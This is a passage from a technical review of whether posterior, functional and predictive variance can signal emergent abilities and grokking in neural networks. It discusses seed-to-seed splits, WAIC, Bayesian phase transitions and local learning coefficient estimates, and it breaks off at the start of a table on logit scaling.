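Separately trained networks can also differ in whether they ever acquire an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, some seeds reached high accuracy and others stayed low, with few in between. The share of successful seeds grew gradually with size, so someone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump.

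They found the same division in language models. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while another reached at least 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. With more than 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. The copies trained with 10% also split into two groups by loss on MMLU, so the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy did not cause the split. Loss on the general training data, however, formed a single smooth cluster.

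This is the "all flip together" case from the dropout calculation, with networks trained from different seeds instead of random passes. If a share *g* of the networks has an accuracy of 1 and the rest have an accuracy of 0, the variance of accuracy between seeds is *g*(1 − *g*), which reaches 0.25 when half succeed. Near such a threshold, a large variance between seeds can reflect two kinds of solution that an average would hide.

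In the addition task, successful seeds appeared abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, while most seeds succeeded only in larger networks. Variation between small networks could therefore give early warning that larger ones are likely to gain the ability. Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, so the warning applies to larger models, not to later training steps. Detecting the successful minority also required labels and many seeds.

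Training runs with the same seed can have different outcomes. Ootani repeated training runs on addition modulo 10 with the same data, batch order and starting weights, changing only the number of processor threads. This alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Of 300 seeds, 49 changed between success (at least 70% test accuracy) and failure, but the total number of successes was similar, at 74 with one thread and 81 with four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, again with almost no change in the total.

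These runs used a tiny model in which test accuracy followed training accuracy fairly closely, so the result may not carry over to larger networks or longer delays. Where it does apply, it limits how early any signal can predict a run's outcome. Two runs from the same seed begin with identical weights and at first differ only by rounding errors, so a variance measured that early is practically the same in both. A yes-or-no forecast based on it must be wrong for one run in each of the 49 pairs with different outcomes, or at least 49 errors in 600 runs. Ootani did not measure how long the paired runs stay close enough for this limit to apply.

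## Posterior variance on the training data as an estimate of the generalisation gap

The measures so far compare predictions on new inputs or check them against test labels. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) summarises a theory in which a variance computed on the training data alone estimates the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss.

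The log-likelihood of a training example is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and it varies across weights sampled from the posterior. The functional variance is the variance of this log-likelihood over the weight samples, summed or averaged over the training examples. Two models with the same training loss can have different functional variances, so the functional variance can provide information that the training loss doesn't. Computing it requires the training labels but no test data.

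### From weight samples to an estimate of test loss

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw S weight settings from the posterior.
2. Record the log-likelihood of every training example under each setting.
3. For each example, take the variance of its S log-likelihoods.
4. Compute the training loss of the averaged prediction.
5. Add the mean variance to that training loss.

The result is the widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC:

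$$\text{WAIC} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta_s)\right) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_s\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta_s)\big]$$

The variance works as a correction because it approximates how much the loss on an example would increase if that example were left out of training. Suppose the log-likelihood of one example has mean μ and variance *V* over the posterior. If *V* is small, the training loss on that example is about −μ − *V*/2. Watanabe gives a formula for the loss on the same example under a posterior fitted to all the others, and for small *V* this is about −μ + *V*/2, which is higher than the training loss by about *V*.

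The table applies this to two training examples, each with three weight samples.

| Probability of the correct answer in each sample | Training loss | Variance | Training loss plus variance | Leave-one-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.0202 | 0.0001 | 0.0203 | 0.0203 |
| 0.99, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.139 | 0.501 | 0.498 |

All three samples fit the first example, so removing it would change little. The fit to the second depends heavily on which weights are sampled, and its training loss underestimates the generalisation loss by about 0.14 nats.

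*Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) lists uses of WAIC including model selection, anomaly detection and the study of evolutionary trees. Most of these uses compare finished models, whereas tracking a transition would require computing the posterior variance repeatedly during one training run.

### Ten parameters and a thousand examples

Watanabe's theory describes the average losses over many possible training sets of size *n*, when *n* is large:

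$$\text{test loss} \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda}{n}, \qquad \text{training loss} \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda - 2\nu}{n}$$

*L*₀ is the lowest loss the model can achieve, and λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower when more nearby weights fit almost as well as the best ones. The singular fluctuation, ν, is half the value that the summed functional variance approaches as *n* grows. The generalisation gap is therefore 2ν/*n*, and the mean functional variance estimates it without requiring the value of λ or ν.

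A regular model has a single best weight setting, from which the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the model can also represent the true distribution, λ and ν both equal half the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, each is 5. The test loss is about 0.005 nats above *L*₀ and the training loss about 0.005 below it, so the gap is about 0.01 nats per example. The functional variance sums to about 10 over the training set, or 0.01 on average. The Akaike information criterion, an older and simpler formula, gives the same figure by dividing the number of parameters by the number of examples.

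Neural networks are singular rather than regular because many weight settings give the same predictions. Counting parameters therefore gives a very poor estimate of the gap. For Qchohi and Rossi's transformer, dividing 19 million weights by the largest effective sample size, 344,000, gives a gap of 55 nats, although guessing uniformly among the 29 answers has a loss of only 3.37 nats. Functional variance avoids this problem because it measures changes in the predictions. Like predictive variance, it is zero for a posterior spread along the curve *uv* = 6 in the earlier two-weight model.

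### The specific-heat reading

Functional variance also has an interpretation borrowed from physics. In a tempered posterior, the likelihood is raised to a power β before it is multiplied by the prior. Setting β to 0 gives the prior, 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and larger values concentrate the distribution on weights that fit the training data more closely. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of the whole training set, then

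$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell] = \mathrm{Var}_\beta[\ell]$$

If ℓ varies widely across the posterior, a small change in β therefore changes the average fit a lot. Likewise, the specific heat of a material, which measures how strongly its average energy responds to temperature, is proportional to the variance of the energy. Here −ℓ corresponds to the energy.

Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, argues that singular fluctuation is this kind of response. But the proof equates the sum of the variances of the individual examples' log-likelihoods with the variance of their total, which ignores covariances between examples. If increasing a weight raises one example's log-likelihood and lowers another's by the same amount, both vary but their total does not. In the regular model with 10 parameters, the individual variances sum to about 10,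 while the variance of the total is about 5. The physical analogy is exact for the variance of the total, but the correction in WAIC is the sum of the individual variances. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, had already proved for linear regression that the variance of the total does not generally estimate the generalisation gap.

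Plummer tested the idea on two small singular models, drawing weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at seven values of β between 0.25 and 2. The first was a mixture of two overlapping bell curves fitted to 200 points. As β rose, the estimated fluctuation and the posterior variance of the share of points assigned to one of the curves both fell smoothly. The second was a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, where the fluctuation fell together with the variance of the matrix's effective rank. The predicted gap also agreed with the measured gap within sampling error. However, Plummer gives two formulas for the estimate, one for each kind of variance, and treats them as interchangeable, so the plots cannot show which one tracked the model's structure.

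A follow-up, *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026), defines the two variances separately, covers a much wider range of β, and adds a neural network with 10 hidden units. As β rises, the effective number of active units falls. Susceptibility, which is β times the posterior variance of a structural measure (here, the effective number of active units), peaks during this fall. The WAIC variance term declines as the redundant units drop out.

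These experiments offer less support for a warning signal than the peaks suggest. Susceptibility includes a factor of β, so it can peak even if the variance only falls. According to the paper, the variance of the total log-likelihood should peak when the posterior reorganises, but the experiments do not report that variance. All the changes also occur as β varies on a fixed dataset, and raising β resembles adding more data of the same kind, not taking more training steps.

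### More weights than examples

Watanabe's expansions keep the number of weights fixed while the number of examples grows. Okuno and Yano asked whether functional variance still estimates the generalisation gap when there are at least as many weights as examples. They studied linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and defined the gap using test data with the same inputs as the training data but fresh label noise. They proved that the expected functional variance converges to this gap, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* however many weights there are.

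The proof requires limits on the total variance of the inputs and on the size of the true coefficients. The gap in this model is the sum of the examples' leverages. An example's leverage is how much the model's prediction for it rises when its training label rises by 1. A model that memorises, reproducing any training labels it receives, has a leverage of 1 on every example. Under Okuno and Yano's conditions, the sum of the leverages stays bounded as the training set grows, so the average leverage falls to zero. The theorem therefore excludes models that memorise, although it covers models with many weights.

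Okuno and Yano's exact formula for the error shows what happens in the excluded cases, such as a lookup table with a separate weight for every training example, fitted to labels that are pure noise.

| Leverage of each example | Gap per example | Expected functional variance per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 (all labels memorised) | 1 | 0.5 |

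The estimate is accurate when each label has little influence on its own prediction, but it is only half the gap when the table memorises everything. It falls short because the variance of an example's log-likelihood depends on both the spread of the predictions and the residual, the difference between the label and the mean prediction. Memorisation removes the residual and therefore much of the variance.

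Drawing weights from the exact posterior requires a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Okuno and Yano replaced this step with Langevin sampling from the fitted weights. On a linear model with 100 examples and 2,000 weights, the change reduced the computing time from 18.9 to 5.3 seconds. The Langevin method also extends to neural networks, for which the exact posterior is unavailable.

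They first tested the Langevin estimate on linear models with 1.5 times as many weights as examples. They compared it with the Takeuchi criterion, a curvature-based variant of Akaike's that other researchers had adapted for deep networks. The values are sums over the training set.

| Variation in the training inputs | Examples | True gap | Langevin estimate | Adapted Takeuchi criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
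| Equal in ten directions, zero elsewhere | 400 | 9.09 | 8.95 | 9.54 |
| Falls quickly from one direction to the next | 800 | 4.46 | 4.34 | 278 |
| Falls slowly, so the theorem does not apply | 800 | 43.46 | 39.42 | 721 |

The Takeuchi criterion roughly counted the directions in which the inputs varied at all. The Langevin estimate was much closer to the generalisation gap because it gave little weight to directions that the prior largely controlled. It was only about 9% too low even where the theorem does not apply.

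The estimate was less accurate for neural networks. Okuno and Yano trained networks with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 150 units on artificial data. With 50 examples, so that every network had more weights than examples, the estimates were between 31% and 65% of the true gap. With 1,000 examples, they were between 73% and 106%.

The test closest to practical use covered seven public regression datasets with 208 to 949 examples each. For each dataset, it compared the sum of the training loss and the Langevin functional variance with a cross-validation estimate of test loss, obtained by training on 90% of the data and testing on the rest. Across the datasets, the rank correlation between the sum and the estimate was 0.75. The training loss alone had a correlation of −0.75 with the estimate, so datasets with lower training loss tended to have higher estimated test loss. This is direct evidence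 that functional variance can provide information that the training loss lacks, although seven datasets are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

The cross-validation figures may also be too low, because each run started from weights already trained on the full dataset, including the held-out examples. The Langevin sum was higher than the cross-validation figure on six of the seven datasets, as one would expect if the cross-validation figures were underestimates.

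None of these tests followed a network through a transition. The networks in the artificial-data experiment trained for at most 300 steps, and the researchers computed the variance only at the end. The sampler also explored a small region. Without the gradient, the noise over its 3,000 steps would have moved each weight by only about 0.17, while the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1.

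### Per-example variance in larger networks

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) later computed the same quantities in larger networks for another purpose. In *The Loss Kernel*, they measured the covariance between the losses on pairs of examples over weights drawn by Langevin sampling, with a penalty that kept the weights near the trained network. The covariance of an example's loss with itself is the variance of that loss, and the sum of these variances over the training set is the functional variance under that local distribution.

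One of their networks was a two-layer transformer trained to perfect accuracy on both addition and division modulo 97. Losses on two problems of the same type tended to change together, while losses on an addition problem and a division problem hardly did, so the method separated the two tasks. On Inception-v1, an image classifier, it grouped photographs into categories such as dogs, birds and musical instruments. The calculation for 10,000 images took three hours on four data-centre processors, and the results depended on the strength of the penalty.

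Adam and colleagues also mapped Inception-v1 at several stages of training. The map had no clear structure at first, then separated animals from objects, and later formed finer groups. But these maps use correlations, which divide out the size of each variance, and the generalisation gap depends on that size. The researchers did not compare the summed variance with the gap at any stage.

A sampling-free method may eventually make repeated measurement easier. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) claims to recover the singular fluctuation from one checkpoint using ordinary forward and backward passes, but lists a version of it that can be measured along a training path as an open problem.

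### A network that has memorised its training set

Functional variance can greatly underestimate the generalisation gap on the plateau before grokking. Suppose a network has memorised half of a modular division table with 97 possible answers, and every weight sample gives each training answer a probability of at least 0.99. The log-likelihood of each training example then lies between −0.01005 and 0, so its variance across weight samples cannot exceed about 0.000025. If the network can only guess on the held-out cells, the gap is about 4.57 nats, roughly 180,000 times larger than the highest possible estimate.

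This limit applies whatever the samples predict for the held-out cells, whether they are all memorisers, all follow the division rule, or are an even mixture of the two. The mixture could show up in epistemic uncertainty measured on the held-out cells, where the samples would disagree, but not in functional variance on the training cells, which every sample fits equally well.

Grokking experiments do not contradict the theorem, because they measure a different gap. Watanabe's gap is measured on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. If new questions were drawn at random from the whole division table, half of them would already be in the training set, whereas grokking experiments test only on the excluded cells. Okuno and Yano's gap differs even more, because it compares old and fresh labels for the same training questions. In modular arithmetic those labels are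 always identical, so the gap would be zero. The theory also assumes a large sample, but as the number of random draws grows, the training set eventually includes every cell, leaving no unseen cells to test on.

Another mismatch is that the theorem concerns the posterior, while a training run produces one set of weights at a time. The exact posterior does not change during training, so neither does its functional variance. If most of the posterior lies on solutions that follow the rule, its functional variance would correctly indicate a small gap for predictions averaged over the posterior. The network being trained could still fail on every held-out cell.

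A sampler started from the current weights describes that network more closely, but its results depend on how far it moves. If it stays near a memorising solution, all its samples may keep the memorised answers. If it moves further, some of those answers may change, and the functional variance would then measure how fragile they are. Salah and Yevick's dropout curves suggest that a network becomes more tolerant of noise as it generalises. If so, functional variance from a sampler that moves far enough should be higher on the plateau than after grokking.

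| Source of the weight samples | Predicted functional variance on the plateau | Predicted functional variance after grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Some fixed value | The same value |
| Sampler that stays very close to the current weights | Near zero | Near zero |
| Sampler wide enough to disturb memorised answers | Higher | Lower, if the new mechanism tolerates more noise |

With a wide sampler, functional variance should also have an earlier peak that is unrelated to grokking. Like epistemic uncertainty, it starts near zero in an untrained network. It should rise while the network fits the training set, when some samples get an example right and others do not, and then fall as the fit becomes secure. An observer could easily mistake that fall for the start of generalisation.

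These are all predictions, and no published study is known to have tracked functional variance through grokking. Adam and colleagues' arithmetic transformer would be a convenient place to start, since their method already produces the loss variance of each example. A test would need to repeat the sampling with the same settings at checkpoints before, during and after the transition, and report the variances instead of the correlations.

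## Transitions of the posterior between competing solutions

The exact posterior changes as the dataset grows, but not while a network trains on a fixed dataset. Sometimes a small increase in data moves nearly all of its probability from one region of weight space to another, which is called a Bayesian phase transition. Researchers have used the theory of these transitions to explain delayed generalisation, and have tracked one quantity from it, the local learning coefficient, during training.

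### Free energy

The free energy of a region of weights is the negative log of the posterior mass in it, before normalisation. The region with the lowest free energy therefore holds the most probability. For a large number of examples *n*, Watanabe's theory gives approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *L* is the average training loss at the region's best weights and λ is the learning coefficient there. The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises regions where few nearby weights fit almost as well as the best ones.

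The logarithm comes from the volume of weights on which the posterior concentrates. With *n* examples, these are the weights whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the minimum. Their volume shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−λ</sup>, and the negative log of *n*<sup>−λ</sup> is λ log *n*. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives some simple cases. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and one that has no effect on the loss adds nothing.

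Suppose a rough solution has a loss of 0.01 and a learning coefficient of 20, while an exact solution has a loss of 0 and a coefficient of 60.

| Examples | Free energy, rough solution | Free energy, exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148 | 414 |
| 10,000 | 284 | 553 |
| 42,600 | 639 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 1,230 | 691 |

The rough solution has most of the posterior probability on small datasets, and the exact solution overtakes it near *n* = 42,600. The change is sharp because the posterior odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The exact solution's share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples, little more than 1% of the dataset.

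The full formula also has smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior. A constant that penalises the exact solution by 10 nats would delay the swap by about 1,100 examples. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) notes that such terms have fairly little effect on transitions at large *n*. Its very small networks compress six inputs into two dimensions. Every known transition during their training led to a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient, like the move from the rough to the exact solution. If we ignore the constants, each of these transitions should have a Bayesian counterpart at some dataset size, and the paper's free-energy plots support several of them.

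### Why the formula does not explain the delay

Grokking does not follow this pattern, because the training loss is already close to zero before the network generalises. If a memorising and a generalising solution both fit the training data perfectly, their free energies are λ log *n*, and the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy at every *n* above 1. If λ is 60 for the memorising solution and 20 for the generalising one, then with 1,124 training examples the generalising solution's free energy is 281 nats lower, and the memorising solution has almost no posterior probability.

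The omitted constants could reverse that ranking on a small dataset. But no term in the formula depends on how long the network has trained, so the delay has to come from the training dynamics. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the learning coefficient determines which solution the posterior favours, while optimisation determines when the network reaches it.

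### The variance peak between two solutions

When two solutions share the posterior, its variance has an extra part that comes from the distance between them. Let *q* be the share of one solution and *D* the distance between their centres. The overall mean lies (1 − *q*)*D* from the centre of that solution and *qD* from the other. Weighting the squared distances by the shares gives *q*(1 − *q*)*D*², so

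$$\text{total variance} = qV_1 + (1-q)V_2 + q(1-q)D^2$$

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances within each solution, summed over the weights. The last term is largest when the shares are equal. Suppose the rough and exact solutions differ by 1 in each of 100 weights, which makes *D*² equal to 100, and each has an internal variance of 0.1.

| Examples | Share of the exact solution | Between-solution variance | Total variance |
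|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 42,400 | 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 42,640 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| 42,900 | 91% | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 43,300 | 99.7% | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The total peaks only if *D*² exceeds the difference between *V*₁ and *V*₂. The same formula applies to predictions, and in grokking the condition can fail because memorising networks may disagree so much on unseen questions that the variance is already high before the transition. If memorising networks guess at random among 97 answers and generalising networks are always right, then *V*₁ and *D*² are both 0.99 and *V*₂ is zero. Predictive variance then falls without first rising as the generalising networks gain probability.

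In real networks, a solution has equivalent copies that differ only in the order of their hidden units. The distances between these copies would also hide the peak in the weight variance, but they would not affect the predictive variance, because the copies make the same predictions.

A method that covers only one solution misses the peak. At the midpoint of the table, a Gaussian fitted to either solution has a variance of 0.1, while the full posterior has a variance of 25.1. Variational inference tends to fit only one solution, because a single Gaussian wide enough to cover both would put much of its mass in the high-loss gap between them. A short Langevin run has the same limitation unless it crosses the gap. The uncertainty peak in Qchohi and Rossi's transformer is probably not a between-solution peak, since IVON fits a single Gaussian and their training set did not grow during the run.

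### Grokking in models that are already Bayesian

Miller and colleagues observed delayed generalisation in models whose training balances fit against complexity, much as free energy does. Their Bayesian neural network used variational inference with a factorised Gaussian, so the fit term was the average cross-entropy and the complexity term was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The task was to tell whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones, while the other 27 were irrelevant.

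The experiments varied the spread of the initial means, with three seeds at each setting. Error fell before complexity did, and validation accuracy caught up with training accuracy while complexity was falling fastest. Starting points that delayed generalisation for longer also kept the network longer in regions of low error and high complexity.

Their main results include no curve of posterior or predictive variance, and the complexity curve cannot replace one. With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean *m* and standard deviation σ adds

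$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

to the complexity. A weight with mean 0 and σ = 0.1 adds 1.8 nats, and it adds nothing once σ has grown to 1. Complexity can therefore fall because the means shrink or because narrow distributions widen. In the second case, posterior variance would rise as the network generalised.

Miller and colleagues also trained Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. A kernel defines that similarity, and training adjusts the kernel's settings. For regression on a sine wave, they used a kernel with two settings and tried three kinds of starting point. Grokking occurred only when training started with low error and high complexity. On two classification tasks, grokking disappeared when they removed the complexity term from the loss.

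They warn that complexity values from different stages of the classification runs may not be comparable, because training changed the prior along with the approximate posterior. Variance would be easy to add to the regression experiment, since a Gaussian process with fixed kernel settings has an exact formula for it.

### A first-order transition among neurons

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes grokking as a first-order transition, in which two distinct states compete and can coexist, as in condensation. The theory covers networks trained with Langevin dynamics until the weights settle into their posterior distribution. The transition occurs as the number of examples, the noise level or the network's width changes, rather than over training time, so the theory can't show whether a signal comes before or after generalisation.

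In one of their models, the target is a linear function of the inputs plus a cubic term in the same direction. Before the transition, every hidden neuron's overlap with that direction fluctuates around zero. Past a critical point, some neurons move to an overlap near 1 or −1, which allows the network to learn the cubic term. Each neuron that moves reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pressure on the others to move. Moved and unmoved neurons therefore coexist over a range of conditions, like droplets in vapour, before all of them move.

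Rubin and colleagues tested this on 200 networks, starting with a width of 700, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they lowered the noise, which has a similar effect to adding data, the networks began to learn the cubic term at a noise variance of about 0.18. The change became sharper as the networks and datasets grew.

Here, different states coexist among neurons within one network, so they do not produce the between-solution peak. If a fraction *f* of the neurons has moved, split evenly between overlaps of 1 and −1, the overlap has mean zero and variance of about *f* across neurons. This variance rises throughout the mixed phase, but it might still be a useful signal because one network contains many neurons to compare. Rubin and colleagues suggest detecting when a network is close to grokking by looking for outliers in the distribution of weights or neuron inputs, but they did not test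 this during training.

The connection to delayed generalisation is also indirect. The main calculations replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance. Their modular-addition model uses every pair of numbers, so it has no held-out pairs. It predicts a mixed phase between noise variances of about 0.227 and 0.175, across which the remaining error falls by 30%. An appendix shows similar changes in the neurons with finite datasets, where a generalisation gap can exist.

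Other researchers dispute that grokking is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites an account that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, which involves no phase transition. The paper argues that a long delay and an abrupt reorganisation do not establish what kind of transition occurred. It proposes comparing systems of different sizes to rule out a smooth change before testing whether the transition is first-order.

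### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is the value of λ around one particular solution. Researchers estimate it at a training checkpoint in four steps:

1. Start a Langevin sampler at the checkpoint's weights *w*\*, and add a pull of strength γ back towards them.
2. Record the training loss at each weight setting it visits.
3. Subtract the loss at *w*\* from the average of the recorded losses.
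4. Multiply the difference by *n*β, where β is the inverse temperature of the sampler.

The result is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w)\big] - \ell(w^*)\Big)$$

where ℓ is the average training loss. With *n*β = 30, an average loss of 0.101 around a checkpoint whose own loss is 0.001 gives an estimate of 3. A network whose loss rises easily when its weights move has a high coefficient. The calculation needs training labels but no test data.

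This is an average rise in loss, while a variance measures how much the loss or the predictions differ between samples. In the ideal case, the rise in total loss, scaled by β, has both mean and variance equal to λ, so either can be used to estimate λ. The two no longer agree if the sampler visits two solutions with different losses, because the variance then also includes the variation between solutions. The mean rise can be negative if the sampler finds weights that fit better than the checkpoint.

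The theoretical coefficient does not depend on how steep the loss is, but the estimate does. In a direction with curvature *h*, the theory always counts ½. If the loss is quadratic, the estimator counts

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

once the sampler has settled. With *n*β = 30 and γ = 5, a curvature of 10 counts as 0.49 and a curvature of 0.01 as only 0.03. A change in the estimate could therefore reflect a change in curvature, even if the theoretical coefficient stayed the same.

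### The coefficient before and after grokking

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. For the 168 networks that grokked, he estimated the coefficient once before grokking and once after. Two measurements per network cannot show whether the coefficient changed before, during or after the rise in accuracy. He made no estimates for the 332 networks that did not grok, so the results cannot show how often the coefficient would give a false alarm.

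To predict the delay, Lakkapragada borrowed a law from chemistry in which reaction time grows exponentially with an energy difference. He plotted the log of the delay against the change in free energy and fitted a line, which had a negative slope and explained little of the variation (low *R*²). His formula predicts a positive slope if its constant is positive, yet he counts the negative slope as support, so even the direction of the relationship is unclear.

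The chemical law also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but the experiment compared only the states. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work. A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

### The coefficient throughout a grokking run

Cullen and colleagues tracked the coefficient through training on the same task with the same share of pairs. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input. They trained it for 100,000 epochs, saved it every 100 epochs and averaged the curves over 100 seeds.

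The coefficient rose to a peak before validation accuracy jumped, then fell as accuracy rose. It kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, then plateaued. Runs with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar results. Higher learning rates led to less severe grokking and a lower peak.

Part of this change came before the change in accuracy, but Cullen and colleagues give no lead time for individual runs. They also report that the coefficient closely followed the validation loss. Validation loss can fall before accuracy jumps, as it did in Power and colleagues' division experiment, so the peak might give no extra warning to someone who already has the loss curve. The peak can, however, be found without validation data.

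Cullen and colleagues also measured the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The trace and the coefficient moved closely together until the end of grokking, after which the trace rose while the coefficient continued to fall. The estimator may explain part of the early agreement, because at the settings they used (*n*β = 30 and γ = 5), each direction with a curvature well below 0.17 adds about three times its curvature to the estimate. The two can diverge later because a steep direction can add no more than ½, however much its curvature grows.

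Cullen and colleagues observed the fall in experiments and interpret it as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one, but this does not follow from their formulas. For a modulus of 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the generalising one, the opposite of the order their interpretation requires. The figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula keeps the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights. The generalising formula also assumes that every hidden unit makes a distinct contribution, and they note that the true value would be lower if fewer did.

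### Developmental stages that the loss does not mark

Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in transformers without first choosing an ability to track. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They then checked whether the network's behaviour or internal structure had changed in each stage. Their main model was a two-layer language model with about three million weights.

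| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and makes better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

None of these boundaries stands out in the loss curve. The first four stages appeared in all five seeds, which makes this the best evidence so far that a measure of the posterior's local geometry can reveal transitions that are hard to see in the overall loss.

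The stages roughly coincided with the changes in behaviour and structure, so the coefficient gave no clear advance warning. The attention heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. However, the researchers found this by examining the heads directly rather than from the coefficient.

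Hoogland and colleagues located boundaries by smoothing the whole curve and looking for points where its slope was close to zero. The result depends on the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance for "close to zero". Locating a boundary also requires data from after it, so someone watching a live run would have to wait for the curve to level off and start moving again before confirming one.

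Their other model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to perform linear regression on examples in its prompt. Two of its four stage boundaries were clearly visible in the loss. Curvature statistics from the Hessian revealed only one of the four, so here the coefficient provided information that the curvature statistics did not.

The regression model acquired its in-context ability between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while its coefficient rose. Cullen and colleagues' networks generalised as the coefficient fell. The regression model's coefficient also fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, but during that period its predictions improved on typical inputs and worsened on unusually large ones. The direction of change alone therefore does not show whether a network has gained an ability.

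### Dependence on the sampler

The estimates also depend on how far the sampler moves. The pull towards the checkpoint limits the spread in a completely flat direction to 1/√γ.

| Experiment | Steps per chain | Step size | γ | Largest spread in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkapragada, modular addition | 500 | 0.003 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | 700 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.45 |
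| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 200 | 0.001 | 100 or 200 | 0.10 or 0.07 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, linear regression | 5,000 | 0.0003 | about 67 | 0.12 |

Hoogland and colleagues give two values of γ for the language model. The two modular-addition studies have the same limit, but with their small step size, Cullen and colleagues' sampler would get only about halfway to it in 700 steps, so longer chains could change their estimates. Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed across runs and treat only relative values as meaningful.

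Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways the estimate can fail. It diverges if the gradient term is too strong, and it doesn't settle if the step size is too small. If the pull keeping the sampler near its starting solution is too weak, the sampler moves to a better solution nearby. They choose settings that prevent such moves, so the sampler can't measure any variance between solutions.

Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so the chosen settings were checked on a selection of earlier checkpoints. Reusing the same random noise at every checkpoint made the curve smoother. The estimates for the language model took about 200 hours on a data-centre GPU. Later runs used fewer chains and took about two hours each on a TPU.

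## When uncertainty falls without better generalisation

A fall in uncertainty is a useful sign of generalisation only if it seldom happens in networks that fail to generalise. Uncertainty can fall without better generalisation because of approximation errors, changes in IVON's effective sample size, larger outputs, wider networks, bigger datasets, or mistakes that all the weight samples share. Larger outputs are a particular problem in grokking experiments, because outputs tend to grow during the long plateau before test accuracy rises.

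### Larger outputs with the same answers

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. With two possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. If the logit for "yes" is larger than the logit for "no" by *m*, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>).

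Multiplying every logit by five does not change the most probable answer, but it can greatly change the uncertainty. Each row of the table has two weight samples.

| Logit gaps in favour of "yes" | Answers | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
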